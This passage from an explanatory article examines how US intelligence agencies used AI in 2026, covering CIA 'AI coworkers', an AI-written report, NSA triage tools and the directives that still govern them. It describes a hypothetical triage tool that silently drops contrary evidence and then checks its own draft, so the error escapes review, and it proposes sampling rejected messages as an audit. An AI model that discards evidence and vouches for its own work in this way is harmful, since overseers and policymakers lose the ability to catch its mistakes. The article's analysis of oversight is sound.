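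The agency could catch the imbalance by checking a random sample of the messages the tool rejects. A sample of 1,100 would contain about ten on an exercise and one on an attack, which should alert the agency to the problem. Reading them at a minute each would take about 18 hours. ICD 505 requires periodic audits and testing, but sets no minimum sample of rejected material. Getting rid of the tool instead would not help, because an analyst who read 100 messages at random would expect to find only one about an attack and one about an exercise.

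### What the agencies said in 2026

CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, Defense One reported. They would also sort incoming material and flag trends. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that Ellis expected them in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years.

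Ellis said the AI coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and Government Executive (2026) reported that humans would still be involved. Ellis's description is fair if an analyst reaches a conclusion and asks AI to word it clearly, but less convincing if AI proposes the key judgments, which are a report's main conclusions.

Combining these tasks in one tool could also hide mistakes. If the tool failed to forward the messages about an exercise, drafted a judgment that an attack was very likely and then checked its own draft, the judgment would match the evidence it had kept. Software can easily find a sentence that combines a confidence level with a probability, which ICD 203 prohibits, but it has much more difficulty detecting that it has discarded the best evidence for another explanation.

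Ellis disclosed in the same speech that the CIA had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. Semafor described the report as written without human involvement, and OODA Loop, reproducing Politico's account, called it "autonomous". The CIA does not appear to have said what the report was about, whether it left the agency, whether anyone checked it first or whether it carried a warning. It may have been a raw report and not finished analysis.

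Defense One's account dates the report to 2025, when the 2024 Framework was in force. The Framework required a warning if the report was based solely on AI output and the CIA disseminated it. The minimum practices were also required if the report was finished intelligence and the CIA produced it after 22 April 2025. No public evidence shows whether the CIA followed either rule.

The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reported that Ellis said humans would keep making the important decisions, but that he also expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. An officer who supervises ten agents may be formally accountable for far more analysis than one person can check.

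CIA Director John Ratcliffe has put more emphasis on speed. He said the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Ratcliffe also promised to correct course, which is reasonable for errors that people notice, such as a false statement in a draft, but offers less protection against a triage tool's omissions, which are harder to notice.

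David Imbordino of the NSA said AI triage could get analysts "to the nuggets" faster, ExecutiveBiz (2026) reported. Triage is probably one of the most valuable uses of AI in intelligence because the NSA collects so much material, and the rules on AI-written reports cover it less than any other use.

### Which rules still apply

When President Trump rescinded NSM-25, the 2024 Framework's two rules ceased to be presidential policy. NSPM-11 contains no rule on AI-written reports. The 2024 rules may still apply within the Intelligence Community because ICD 505 refers to them, depending on how lawyers read that directive.

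ICD 505's rules on notice and accountability do not refer to NSM-25, so they do not depend on that question. ODNI's directives on analysis, sourcing and AI were still listed in July 2026, as was the 2024 citation standard, with no sign that any of them had been rescinded. An intelligence agency can therefore still send policymakers a report written entirely by AI, but it must normally tell them so, and the report must meet the usual standards for analysis and sourcing.

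Those directives bind only the Intelligence Community. If a Commerce Department office outside it had AI write a report on foreign chip factories today, no published government-wide rule would specifically require a warning.

Since December 2025, Congress has required the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs, including its efficacy, transparency and accountability, according to the statute's text on PolicyRisk. This duty covers triage tools, and an agency that took it seriously would measure how many important messages those tools discard. The statute does not require the agency to give that figure to the analysts who use the tools or to the policymakers who read the analysts' reports.
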